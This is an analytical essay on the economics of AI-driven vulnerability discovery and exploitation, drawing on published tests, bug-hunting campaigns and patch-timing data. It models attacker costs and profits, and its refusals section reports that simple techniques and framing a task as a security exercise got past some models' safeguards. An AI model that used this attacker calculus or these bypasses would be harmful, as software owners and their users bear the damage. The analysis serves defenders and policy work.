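An attacker needs a new attempt for each website whose flaw is unique to it. *AI Agents vs Humans* describes a test by Wiz, which sells cloud security, and Irregular, which tests models for AI developers. They built ten websites with flaws modelled on real incidents and had three models from 2025 attack them. The models broke into nine. Including failed runs, a success cost less than $1 on six of these sites and between $1 and $10 on the other three. On those three, a run cost around $2 and worked 30% to 60% of the time, which implies roughly $3.30 to $6.70 per success.

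When the agents had to search a whole domain instead of one named site, they found fewer flaws and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. Wiz says its figures omit the cost of developing the agent, adapting it to a target and paying anyone who supervises it. Fortune (2026) reported that the challenges took under $50 in model costs and would cost close to $100,000 with human labour. The eight bug bounties that Wiz lists beside the challenges total $92,300, so the human labour estimate may reflect bounties rather than wages.

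At RAND, a non-profit institute, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found similarly low costs in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. They used capture-the-flag exercises, in which the attacker breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden code. People with 2025 chatbots had almost never solved the harder exercises in eight hours. In 2026 a coding agent using Anthropic's models solved each of these in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. One agent saved time and money by building on a break-in that another had left unfinished. Real systems could likewise be cheaper to attack when an earlier intruder's changes remain in place.

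Kassianik and colleagues ran agents three times on each of 39 such exercises. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 94.1% of its runs, at a reported cost of $1.16 per solved exercise. That figure is the cost of all three runs on every exercise divided by the number of exercises solved, so each successful run cost about 39 cents, including the cost of failed runs.

Attempts on live systems cost more. HackerOne, which sells security testing, puts the cost of running ARTEMIS on the university network at $18 to $60 an hour. Wiz describes a real investigation in which an agent made about 500 tool calls over an hour without finding how an intruder had got in. The agent kept working on the few pages it had been given, while a person who searched more widely found the entry point in about five minutes.

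An agent on a live network also has to avoid detection. Heelan points out that an attacker can search for an exploit offline, but one wrong action inside a victim's network may end the operation. Simulated networks rarely include this risk, and AISI's simulations have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. If defenders notice one attempt in 50 and the attacker then loses $200 worth of servers and accounts, detection adds an average of $4 to the cost of each attempt. This would more than double c for an agent whose attempts otherwise cost less than $4.

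Preparation can cost far more than the attacks. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to attack six recent versions of Firefox. All six attacks succeeded, at about $1,000 each in computing costs. The whole Firefox project, including building a realistic test environment, cost over $100,000, or more than $16,000 per version. They spent around another $100,000 on Chrome and got no working exploit.

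### When to stop spending on a target

An attacker can also choose how much to spend. A longer run gives the agent more chances to recover from mistakes, which raises the success rate S, but each extra dollar usually helps less than the last. One more dollar is worth spending as long as

ρ · w · (m · V − k) × (increase in S from that dollar) > $1

If a target certainly has a suitable flaw (ρ = 1) and a working exploit brings in $100 on average after later costs, spending another dollar increases expected profit only if it raises the success rate by more than one percentage point. The table shows the expected profit at three token prices, using invented success rates.

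| Tokens used | Success rate | Profit at $40 per million | Profit at $10 per million | Profit at $1 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 30% | −$10 | $20 | $29 |
| 2 million | 45% | −$35 | $25 | $43 |
| 4 million | 55% | −$105 | $15 | $51 |
| 8 million | 61% | −$259 | −$19 | $53 |
| 16 million | 64% | −$576 | −$96 | $48 |

At $40 per million tokens, the attacker leaves the target alone. At $10, the best choice in the table is 2 million tokens, so the attacker spends $20. At $1, the best choice is 8 million tokens, which cost $8. Spending falls by only 60% when the price drops 90% from $10 to $1, because the attacker uses four times as many tokens. Spending would rise again if a better model could make use of longer runs, or if the target were more valuable. For a success worth $1,000, the best choice at $10 per million would be 8 million tokens, which cost $80.

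Kassianik and colleagues give figures for one such choice. With a limit of 80 cents per run, the small open-weight model DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% of its challenges and spent an average of 26 cents. A limit of $2.10 raised success to 86.4% and average spending to 42 cents. The additional successes therefore cost about $1.53 each, compared with 34 cents for those achieved under the lower limit. The higher limit is still worthwhile if a success is worth as little as $10, although on a target with no flaw the agent may spend the extra $1.30 and find nothing.

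The gain from a larger budget depends heavily on the model. Spending more than 80 cents raised the share of challenges solved by 18.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 but only 2.6 for GPT-5.5, which had already solved most of them by that point. A weaker model may stop making progress before its budget is spent. In AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. In Heelan's work on the QuickJS exploits, by contrast, the budget ran out while the models were still finding solutions.

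### Refusals, bans and open-weight models

AI companies try to keep attackers from using their models by training the models to refuse, banning accounts and restricting access to the most capable models. Refusals add little to the token bill. In the tests by Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol refused in 106 of 117 runs, and all 117 runs together cost $1.55. Claude Fable 5 refused in all 117. After the testers' account passed OpenAI's identity check, Sol's success rate rose from 9.4% to 87.2%, though Kassianik and colleagues caution that other conditions may have changed between the two sets of runs.

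Getting around a provider's restrictions costs attackers money. If a usable account costs $50 and the provider bans it after 20 attempts, bans add $2.50 to each attempt. If the ban comes only after 1,000 attempts, they add five cents. Quick detection of misuse can therefore matter more to the attacker than the price of tokens. Under a restricted release, outsiders can't buy access at any list price. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders so that they could find and fix flaws first.

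Open-weight models limit how much these measures can add to c, because an attacker can switch to one whenever a closed model becomes too expensive or unavailable. Developers can't ban a user who runs a private copy of an open-weight model, and users can often remove the training that makes it refuse requests. For easier tasks, switching already saves money. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated an average cost of $15.17 with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. In a similar comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI used the developers' advertised prices, so attackers who rent their own machines may pay more or less.

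For harder attacks, the limit depends on how far open-weight models trail the leading models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported in September that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits autonomously, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked against safeguarded Claude models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer. However, Ament and colleagues also met no refusals when they used GLM-5.3 against Firefox after describing the task as a security exercise.

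Estimates of the lag differ somewhat. AISI found in July that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind the best closed models on security tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a joint test that month by AISI and its US counterpart, placed the Chinese model Kimi K3 significantly below the newest closed models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the lag at six to seven months in October. On Epoch AI's index of security ability, GLM-5.3 scored 160, against 165 for Mythos Preview and 171 for the leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, though some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

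The gap may have narrowed since. On 3 December, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models. That comparison covers general ability, but Ament and colleagues had noted that early results suggested the model might also be stronger than GLM-5.3 at hacking. A restricted release therefore seems to keep a new ability from most attackers for about half a year. If the cost of a fixed ability falls five- to tenfold a year, it falls two- to threefold in that time, so when attackers get the ability, they may pay less for it than the first authorised users did.

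## Hit rates and the cost of searching targets that yield nothing

An attempt that costs a few dollars can still lead to a success that costs thousands. The hit rate is ρ · S, the share of targets that hold a suitable flaw times the chance that the agent exploits it. An attacker therefore needs 1 / (ρ · S) attempts on average for each working exploit:

cost per success = c / (ρ · S)

In the earlier example, where each attempt costs $3 and 0.1% of attempts succeed, the attacker spends $3,000 per success, $2,997 of it on attempts that yield nothing. Doubling the hit rate saves the attacker as much as halving the price of an attempt.

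*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The researchers ran Anthropic's Mythos Preview about a thousand times for a total of less than $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw, which lets an outsider crash the machine, cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. An attacker who needed that flaw would have had to pay for the whole search, roughly 400 times as much. The other runs produced several dozen lesser findings. Pesoli and colleagues calculate that each finding cost at most $417 to $833, if "several dozen" means 24 to 48.

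The hit rate also depends on what the attacker needs. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues ran the same model once on each of about 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in outside data, in roughly a thousand open-source projects. It caused a crash in the two mildest severity grades in 595 runs (8.5%) but took full control of the program in only ten (0.14%). An attacker who needs full control would pay for about 700 runs per success. At $20 a run, about the average for OpenBSD, that comes to about $14,000. The older Opus 4.6 never took full control in the same test, so its cost per success was at least 7,000 times the price of a run.

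### Why benchmark scores overstate hit rates

Most published success rates measure only S. Benchmark builders choose programs they know contain a flaw, which sets ρ to 1. ExploitGym, for example, consists of 898 vulnerabilities that developers have already patched. Microsoft reported in May 2026 that its system of more than 100 agents had found all 21 flaws that its engineers had planted in a test driver, and 96% of the flaws confirmed over five years in one Windows component. If one real target in 500 held such a flaw, an agent that exploited 96% of those flaws would have a hit rate of 0.19%.

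Two results for Mythos Preview suggest how large the difference can be. In a test on Firefox, the model wrote a working exploit in 181 of 250 trials (72.4%). Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* points out that every trial started from a crash someone had already found, and that the testers had removed the browser's sandbox and other protections. On the 7,000 entry points, where the model had to find a flaw first, it took full control about 500 times less often. The two tests used different software, so selection may not explain the whole gap.

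Hints raise scores further. The tasks in *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), for example, specify the type of flaw and the source files to review. Pesoli and colleagues object that rediscovering a known flaw skips the expensive part of the work. They would rather know how much time and money a system spends before it finds the right part of the code without help.

Benchmarks can also understate an agent's chances, because the agent usually has to find one particular flaw, while an attacker can use any. During the *SEC-bench Pro* runs, agents came across two unknown flaws in Chrome's V8, one of which earned a $20,000 bounty. But the agents were reviewing files that the testers had picked because of an earlier flaw.

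A benchmark without clean targets is also a poor measure of false alarms. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) tested detection tools on 265 known flaws and then on 24 live open-source projects. Of 6,442 warnings sampled from the live projects, 5,896 (about 92%) were false. The sample includes warnings from both conventional and AI tools, and it dates from January, before the strongest models of 2026.

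### The browser-extension experiment

Carlini and colleagues ran an early test on software that nobody had chosen for its flaws. In 2025 they picked 200 extensions at random from the top entries in each category of the Chrome Web Store, keeping only those with fewer than 1,000 users and less than 500 kilobytes of code. They gave each extension's code to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and asked it to report any vulnerabilities it found. They had hoped the model would also write exploits to prove its reports, but it couldn't, so they checked every report by hand.

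The model reported 54 vulnerabilities, of which 19 were real, or 35%.

| Severity | Reported | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 13 | 3 | 23% |
| Medium | 41 | 16 | 39% |
| All | 54 | 19 | 35% |

Running the model cost $270, or $1.35 per extension. That is about $14 per real flaw and $90 per serious one, excluding any payment for human checking. At most 1.5% of extensions yielded a serious flaw. That is ten times the rate at which Mythos Preview took over the well-tested open-source programs, although confirming a flaw is much easier than producing a working exploit.

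Carlini and colleagues concluded that the attack did not yet pay and called its cost "currently prohibitively expensive". They noted that the average bounty on HackerOne for this type of flaw, which lets an attacker run code in someone else's web page, was $501, and that the companies paying it had millions of users. The $501 figure doesn't show that spending $90 to find a flaw would pay, because an extension with under 1,000 users is worth far less to an attacker than a website with millions. To recover $90 from 1,000 users, the attacker has to make an average of nine cents per user, including those who are never harmed. If a flaw's value rose in proportion to the number of users, $501 for a million users would correspond to 50 cents for a thousand.

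The verdict was therefore reasonable, but it depended on a price that has since fallen. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a fixed ability falls five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, the same search would cost roughly $1 to $4 per serious flaw two years after the experiment, if the flaws were still there. They may well be, because Carlini and colleagues reported all of them and only one developer replied with a patch.

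### False positives and the price of checking

Checking the 35 false reports costs money too, which Pesoli and colleagues include in their formula for the cost of a validated finding:

cost per validated finding = (C_G + C_V) / (N · π)

C_G is the cost of generating the reports, C_V is the cost of checking them, N is the number of reports and π is the share that are real. C_V equals N times the hours spent checking each report times the checker's hourly wage.

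Suppose checking an extension report takes a person ten minutes at $60 an hour. The 54 reports then cost $540 to check, twice as much as the model did, and the total is $810. Each real flaw costs $43 instead of $14, and each serious flaw $270 instead of $90. Even if the model were free, a real flaw would cost $28. An attacker who checked only the 13 reports that the model rated as serious would spend $400 in total, or $133 per serious flaw.

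For complicated software, checking takes much longer. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports about Firefox from Opus 4.6, and Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues assume that checking each report takes half an hour to two hours at $100 to $250 an hour, so checking all 112 would cost $5,600 to $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 per accepted vulnerability. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues say that all 112 reports were true positives. Both counts can be right, because a report may describe a genuine bug that poses no security risk. An attacker gains nothing from such a bug, so the relevant hit rate is 22 out of 112, or about 20%.

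The same ambiguity affects the largest public record of AI findings. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had collected 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software, and outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 they reviewed, or 94.2%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the firms reviewed only about 17% of the candidates, and that duplicates and flaws the maintainers decline to fix count as valid. A duplicate of a flaw that someone has already patched is worthless to an attacker, but a flaw that maintainers won't fix could stay open for years.

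Models also tend to overrate the severity of flaws. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reports that, among findings assessed by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Reviewers working with Anthropic examined 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical and confirmed that rating for 62.4%, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

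Automatic tests can replace some of this checking. They are most reliable for memory errors, which a standard tool detects when the program runs. Pesoli and colleagues expect more trouble with errors of logic, such as a program that lets the wrong person approve a payment, because testing for them requires knowing what the program was supposed to do. Tests can also mislead, as in one search of Windows drivers where the agents sometimes crashed the machine by accident and took the crash as proof of a flaw that didn't exist.

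### What searches of real software have cost

ydinkin's *100+ Kernel Bugs in 30 Days* is one of the few accounts of such a search that give both total spending and confirmed findings. Two researchers collected 1,654 Windows drivers, the programs that let the operating system control hardware, and had agents examine 202 of them for about $600. The agents reported 521 potential vulnerabilities. The researchers confirmed 15 by hand and estimated that over 100 were exploitable.

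The researchers spent $1.15 per report, about $6 per flaw they believed exploitable, and $40 per flaw they confirmed. ydinkin gives $4 per bug, which is close to the cost per driver with at least one report. The $40 figure probably overstates model spending per real flaw, because the researchers ran short of time to check reports before they ran short of real flaws. None of these figures includes the researchers' own weeks of work. Most of the flaws help only someone who already has a user account on the machine, so an attacker would need another way in.

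Finding flaws in WordPress plugins, the add-ons for a popular website system, cost even less. Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality* reports that researchers from TrendAI and CHT Security found more than 300 critical zero-days in 72 hours of scanning, at an average of about $20 each. Automatic tests removed over 80% of the false positives, but a person still spent 30 to 60 minutes verifying each finding. At $60 an hour, that adds $30 to $60 per finding, which is more than the search cost.

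The $20 figure is hard to reconcile with the 222 million tokens that the researchers' system logged. It implies a total of about $6,000, or $27 per million tokens, whereas AISI's runs with Opus 4.6 cost 85 cents per million. Either much of the work wasn't logged or the flaws cost less to find than the researchers thought. Steven Yu of TrendAI warned against applying the price elsewhere, because plugin code varies so much in quality and volunteers write a lot of it. The agents also couldn't complete some exploits because they required a paid account or a code sent to a phone.

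Heavily tested software can also be cheap to search. The Next Web's *An AI agent found 21 zero-days in FFmpeg for $1,000* describes a run by the startup depthfirst on FFmpeg, a video library that nearly every major video service uses.

| Software searched | Model cost | Findings counted | Cost per finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordPress plugins | about $6,000 (implied) | over 300 verified | about $20 |
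| 202 Windows drivers | about $600 | 15 confirmed by hand | $40 |
| FFmpeg | about $1,000 | 21 zero-days | $48 |
| 200 browser extensions | $270 | 3 of high severity | $90 |
| OpenBSD | under $20,000 | several dozen | at most $417–$833 |

These are costs per flaw, but an attacker also needs a working exploit. Pesoli and colleagues cite an experiment in which several hundred attempts to exploit Firefox flaws with Opus 4.6 cost about $4,000. The attempts produced two crude exploits for a version of the browser without its usual protections. That is about $2,000 per exploit, far more than the cost of most flaws in the table. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in a rerun of the experiment, which suggests that the cost of producing an exploit has since fallen sharply.

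The table probably makes the economics look better than they are in another way. A team that spends $5,000 on a search and finds nothing has little reason to publish the result. An attacker who picks a type of software at random should expect to do worse than these five examples.

### Searching in two stages

The driver researchers kept their bill down by analysing only 202 of the 1,654 drivers. Ordinary software ranked the drivers by how much they exposed to an attacker, and the agents looked at the most promising ones. Similarly, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues had the model score every file in each project from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting bug, and started with the highest-scoring files.

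To see when such a first pass pays for itself, let c₁ be its price per target and c₂ the price of a full search. The first pass sends on a share q of all targets, and a share r of the targets that a full search would have broken into. Every target costs c₁ and a fraction q of them also cost c₂, so

cost per success = (c₁ + q · c₂) / (ρ · S · r)

Without the first pass, the cost per success is c₂ / (ρ · S). The first pass lowers it when

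c₁ + q · c₂ < r · c₂

c₁ / c₂ < r − q

If the first pass costs a hundredth as much as a full search, it pays for itself only when the share of exploitable targets it keeps is more than one percentage point higher than the share of all targets it keeps. A first pass that keeps targets at random keeps the same share of both, so it never pays for itself, however little it costs.

A decent filter greatly changes the result of the example in which searching 100,000 targets at $3 each only just broke even. The full search yields 100 working exploits, worth $3,000 each on average because only half are still usable. The table adds a first pass that costs three cents per target, with invented figures for its accuracy.

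| First pass | Exploitable targets kept (r) | All targets kept (q) | Total cost | Working exploits | Cost per exploit | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | $300,000 | 100 | $3,000 | $0 |
| Moderate | 80% | 10% | $33,000 | 80 | $413 | $207,000 |
| Strict | 30% | 1% | $6,000 | 30 | $200 | $84,000 |
| Random | 10% | 10% | $33,000 | 10 | $3,300 | −$3,000 |

The moderate filter lowers the break-even value of a successful attack from $16,000 to $5,650, nearly as much as a tenfold cut in the price of every attempt would. The strict filter produces the cheapest exploits but earns less, because it discards 70 of the 100 exploits the attacker could have had. It would suit an attacker with little money and an unlimited supply of targets better. For $33,000, such an attacker could screen 550,000 targets and obtain 165 exploits.

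When targets are limited, the attacker has to compare the money saved with the value of the exploits missed. If G is what a working exploit earns on average, the first pass increases profit when

(1 − q) · c₂ − c₁ > ρ · S · (1 − r) · G

The moderate filter saves $2.67 per target and misses one exploit in every 5,000 targets, so it is worth using when G is below $13,350. Above that, it is more profitable to search every target in full. Cheap first passes therefore suit attacks on the long tail of low-value targets, while a high-value target may justify a full search even if it looks unpromising. The formula may somewhat understate the value of filters because it treats the missed exploits as typical, when they may belong mostly to difficult targets where the full search would often have failed too.

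Published searches rarely give r, because measuring it means also searching the targets that the filter rejected. In the driver study, the filter kept 202 of 1,654 drivers, about 12%, at almost no cost. It lowered the cost per flaw as long as those 202 held more than 12% of the exploitable flaws. That seems likely, since 158 of them produced at least one report, but nobody has examined the other 1,452 drivers.

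A final filtering pass can cut the cost of checking. *TitanCA* (Zhang, 2026) describes a four-stage system in which each stage removes more false positives. The system found 203 confirmed zero-days in open-source software. The same trade-off applies, since a strict final check also discards some real flaws.

### Better models and fewer easy flaws

Better models raise S. Scores on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Better models also raise ρ in practice, because flaws that were too subtle for an earlier model become worth looking for. Mythos Preview found 271 bugs in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 148.

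Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, point out that a fixed system contains a finite number of flaws, so a defender who invests enough could find them all. If each scan finds half of the remaining flaws and defenders fix them, one eighth are left after three scans, and an attacker who used to pay $3,000 per exploit pays $24,000. A tenfold fall in the price of an attempt would bring that down to $2,400. But if the defenders' model misses the same flaws on every scan, an attacker using the same model will find nothing after the first scan, however much they spend.

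The program curl, which transfers data over the internet, may already be close to this point. Other AI tools had helped fix 200 to 300 bugs in the eight to ten months before Mythos Preview examined it, according to besthub.dev's *cURL Founder Tests Anthropic Mythos on 176K Lines of C Code*. Mythos Preview then reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After hours of review, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg (2026), and his team accepted one low-severity vulnerability. A later batch from Anthropic's scanner did little better. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 34 published reports, of which curl rejected 19, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine.

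The results for FFmpeg suggest the opposite. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues had already spent roughly $10,000 searching it with Mythos Preview when depthfirst found 21 flaws in it for roughly $1,000. Some of these may have been among the flaws that Anthropic had reported privately, but the library evidently still had flaws to find, even after so many people had tested it.

Flaws in software as a whole show no sign yet of running out. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI vulnerability research, found that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026 and that a growing share were high or critical in severity. Severe bugs that had survived ten years or more in widely used code turned up several times as often as before. Wordfence's *Quarterly WordPress Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counted 2,738 new vulnerabilities in the first quarter, 23.7% more than in the previous quarter.

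These totals are weak evidence about hit rates, though. If twice as many people search and each finds as much as before, disclosures double while the hit rate stays the same. Disclosures could even rise while each search finds less. Findings per dollar on the same software over time would be a better measure, but hardly anyone publishes it.

Hit rates will probably diverge. Attackers should find less each year in software whose owners scan it with strong models and fix the results, unless the attackers have a better model, while each new model finds more in neglected software. Free scanning could narrow the gap. Anthropic now offers it to open-source projects that ask, and Wordfence's *A New Threat Landscape Meets A New Kind of Defender* (2026) says that the company began its own AI search for WordPress flaws to keep attackers from getting ahead. But a scan lowers ρ only when someone fixes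 what it finds. According to KIberblick, maintainers had released fixes for 629 of Anthropic's 37,966 candidate flaws by early November. Attackers could still find the real flaws among the rest.

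## How fast targets are patched, and what delay does to profit

An attacker earns nothing from an exploit on a machine whose owner has already installed the fix. The break-even formula accounts for this in w, the chance that the flaw is still open when the agent finishes. The earlier example assumed w was 50%, but it depends on how quickly owners patch and how quickly the attacker works.

### An exploit as an asset that loses value

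Suppose that every day owners patch a fraction λ of the systems still open. After d days, (1 − λ)^d of the systems remain open. When λ is small, this is very nearly

w = e^(−λd)

The share falls to half after about 0.69/λ days, so a median patching time of M days implies λ = 0.69/M. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that the median time to patch grew by 11 days in the latest edition of Verizon's yearly study of data breaches. A rise from 32 days to 43, for example, would lower λ from 2.2% to 1.6% a day. The table compares these two medians with two shorter ones.

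| Median time to patch | Still open after 1 day | After 7 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 days | 98% | 89% | 62% |
| 32 days | 98% | 86% | 52% |
| 14 days | 95% | 71% | 23% |
| 3 days | 79% | 20% | 0.1% |

If 10,000 servers have the flaw and each one reached is worth $5 on average, an exploit that is ready at once is worth $50,000. If the median time to patch is 43 days, the exploit loses about $800 of that value on the first day and is worth $30,800 after a month. An attacker who needs a month to write the exploit still collects most of the money, though an AI agent that needs a day collects 60% more. Speed matters more to attackers when defenders patch quickly. With a median of three days, an attacker who needs a month reaches only ten servers, while an agent that needs a day reaches almost 8,000.

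The model fails for long delays. With a median of 43 days, about one system in 130,000 would still be open after two years, yet Allodi and Massacci found that attackers kept using an exploit for about that long. Some owners evidently never patch. If u is their share, then

w = u + (1 − u) · e^(−λd)

and w never falls below u. An exploit may lose half its value in six weeks and then keep a tenth of it for years.

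### From discovery to patch

The time an attacker has depends on three intervals: from a flaw's discovery to its patch, from the patch to its installation, and from publication to the first attack.

Finders usually keep a new flaw private for 90 days or until a patch is available, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*, an article on the flaws that Mythos Preview found. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch, according to figures that Anthropic published in May 2026 and Glitchwire repeated. But maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The average presumably covers only those 75, so the typical wait is probably much longer.

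By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws (12%). *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a lower count by the security company VulnCheck, with 217 flaws marked fixed and another 4,866 reported. According to KIberblick, the counts differ because Anthropic included every reported flaw for which maintainers had released a fix, whether or not they replied, while VulnCheck counted only ledger entries with the status "fixed".

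The choice of count matters even more for the trend. VulnCheck found only 15 additional fixes between early September and early November, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings. Anthropic's own count of patched flaws rose by 208 from the 421 that Garrity had recorded in September. Even by Anthropic's count, findings grew more than 50 times as fast as patches.

Many of those findings may be false or trivial. Still, Anthropic says that it and its partners have confirmed many real flaws that they haven't had the capacity to report. An attacker who finds one of these has more time to exploit it, because the software's maintainers haven't started on a patch. Checking findings carefully before reporting them may speed up patching. KIberblick's publisher runs a small AI search, checks every finding before sending it, and says that projects have fixed 80% of its 120 reports. Those reports cover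 only 15 projects, and the publisher is describing its own product.

### From patch to installation

A released patch protects only the people who install it, as Anthropic notes on its dashboard. Vulnerability exploitation accounted for 31% of breaches from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). It overtook stolen credentials to become the most common way into a network for the first time in the 19-year history of Verizon's study.

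CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers attribute the change more to organisations falling behind on patches than to AI. In the model, if the median time to patch rises from 32 days to 43, an attacker who takes 30 days to prepare reaches roughly 18% more systems without working any faster.

### From publication to first attack

Published figures for the time before a first attack range from months to less than zero, and sources measure it differently. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives a mean time to exploit from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) measures from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* uses the time until a flaw enters the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities. Carrier Management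 (2026) cites an average from an adviser at the security company Recorded Future, who did not define it.

| Source | Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Mean time to exploit | 63 days (2018) | below zero (2025) |
| Garrity | Median, publication to evidence of exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Rapid7 | Median time to CISA's list | 8.5 days | 5 days |
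| Recorded Future | Average time to exploit | 72 hours (2025) | 24 hours (2026) |

Mandiant's average time to exploit can be negative because it counts from the release of the patch, so an attack 20 days before the patch counts as −20. If attackers exploit seven flaws 20 days before the patch and three flaws 30 days after it, the mean is −5 days, even though defenders had 30 days to patch three of the ten flaws. The real split may be close to seven in ten. Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 90 vulnerabilities that were disclosed in 2025 and exploited as zero-days, and its total for exploited vulnerabilities that year was 127.

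A negative average therefore describes only the first attacker to exploit a flaw, who may be acting alone. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint that at least two groups exploited before Microsoft released its patches and three more exploited afterwards. Prompt patching could have stopped only the three later groups.

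Garrity's median is so much longer partly because it includes old flaws. A 2022 vulnerability that attackers first use in 2026 enters the sample as a four-year delay. The fall from 120 days to 80 may also partly reflect a surge of new vulnerabilities, which gives attackers more recent ones to choose from. But *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that attackers exploited 23.4% of the flaws in the sample on or before the day of publication, down from 28.9% in 2025 and close to the 23.6% recorded in 2024. The evidence for faster attacks after publication is thus stronger than the evidence for more attacks before it.

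### Why a patch can help attackers

A patch changes the faulty code, so anyone who compares the old version with the new one can see where the flaw was. The attacker no longer has to search the whole program. Ament and colleagues used public fixes this way to build their Firefox exploits.

Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that 141 vulnerabilities were exploited in the first eight months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Google's researchers attribute the increase to quick attacks on high-risk published flaws rather than to a surge in zero-days. Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote the study, raised the possibility that criminals find it easier to have AI compare patches and product versions than to look for unknown flaws.

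Withholding patches would not solve the problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that a flaw affects 1,000 systems and attackers have a 5% chance per year of finding it on their own. If the maker releases a patch, there is a 20% chance that someone turns it into an exploit within a day, when 984 systems are still open, so an average of 197 systems are exposed. Keeping quiet exposes an average of 50 systems in the first year and becomes the worse choice only in the fifth, when its cumulative average passes 197.

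AI raises both the risk that attackers find a flaw unaided and the risk that they turn its patch into an exploit. If attackers have a 20% chance per year of finding the flaw unaided, withholding the patch exposes an expected 200 systems in the first year. If they are certain to turn the patch into an exploit within a day, releasing it exposes 984. Installing the patch on half of the systems during that day would cut this to about 500, but finding flaws faster would not by itself reduce it.

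### More than 100,000 vulnerabilities in a year

Vulnerability discovery has sped up. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities for 2026 by 13 November. A separate tally, CVE.ICU, stood at 97,664 the next morning, more than double the 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the new vulnerabilities to AI-assisted searches. Anthropic's searches account for only 442 of them, so other people using AI tools found most of them.

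The exploited share is the number of vulnerabilities with first evidence of exploitation in a period, divided by the number published in that period. It has stayed near 1.4%, after being as high as 2.7% in the second half of 2023. In the first half of 2026, 495 vulnerabilities had first evidence of exploitation, some of them published in earlier years. Garrity found that this number had increased by 10% over the previous six months, while publications increased by 45%.

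Attackers have exploited flaws found with AI at about the same rate. Of the 1,061 flaws that Garrity could attribute to AI-assisted discovery, they had exploited 14, or 1.3%. Both percentages will probably rise somewhat, since evidence of an attack often appears months or years after publication. The number exploited within 31 days of publication is easier to compare over time. It was about 200 in the first half of 2026, 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. Google's count grew more, with 141 in eight months, equivalent to about 210 in a year and two thirds more than in 2025. Disclosures grew faster still, more than doubling from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August.

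Additional patches can delay the important ones. A team that installs ten patches a week keeps up if it receives ten a week. If it starts to receive 20 a week and installs them in order, it has 100 waiting after ten weeks, and a patch that arrives then waits another ten weeks. Faster discovery of vulnerabilities has then given attackers more time to exploit them, even though the team installs patches at the same rate as before.

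The team can avoid much of this by installing urgent patches first, if it can tell which ones they are. If attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws, a team with 20 patches a week will have an urgent one only about every three or four weeks. CISA's latest guidance also prioritizes urgent patches, and recommends installing them within as little as three days when, for example, there is evidence of exploitation or attackers could automate the attack.

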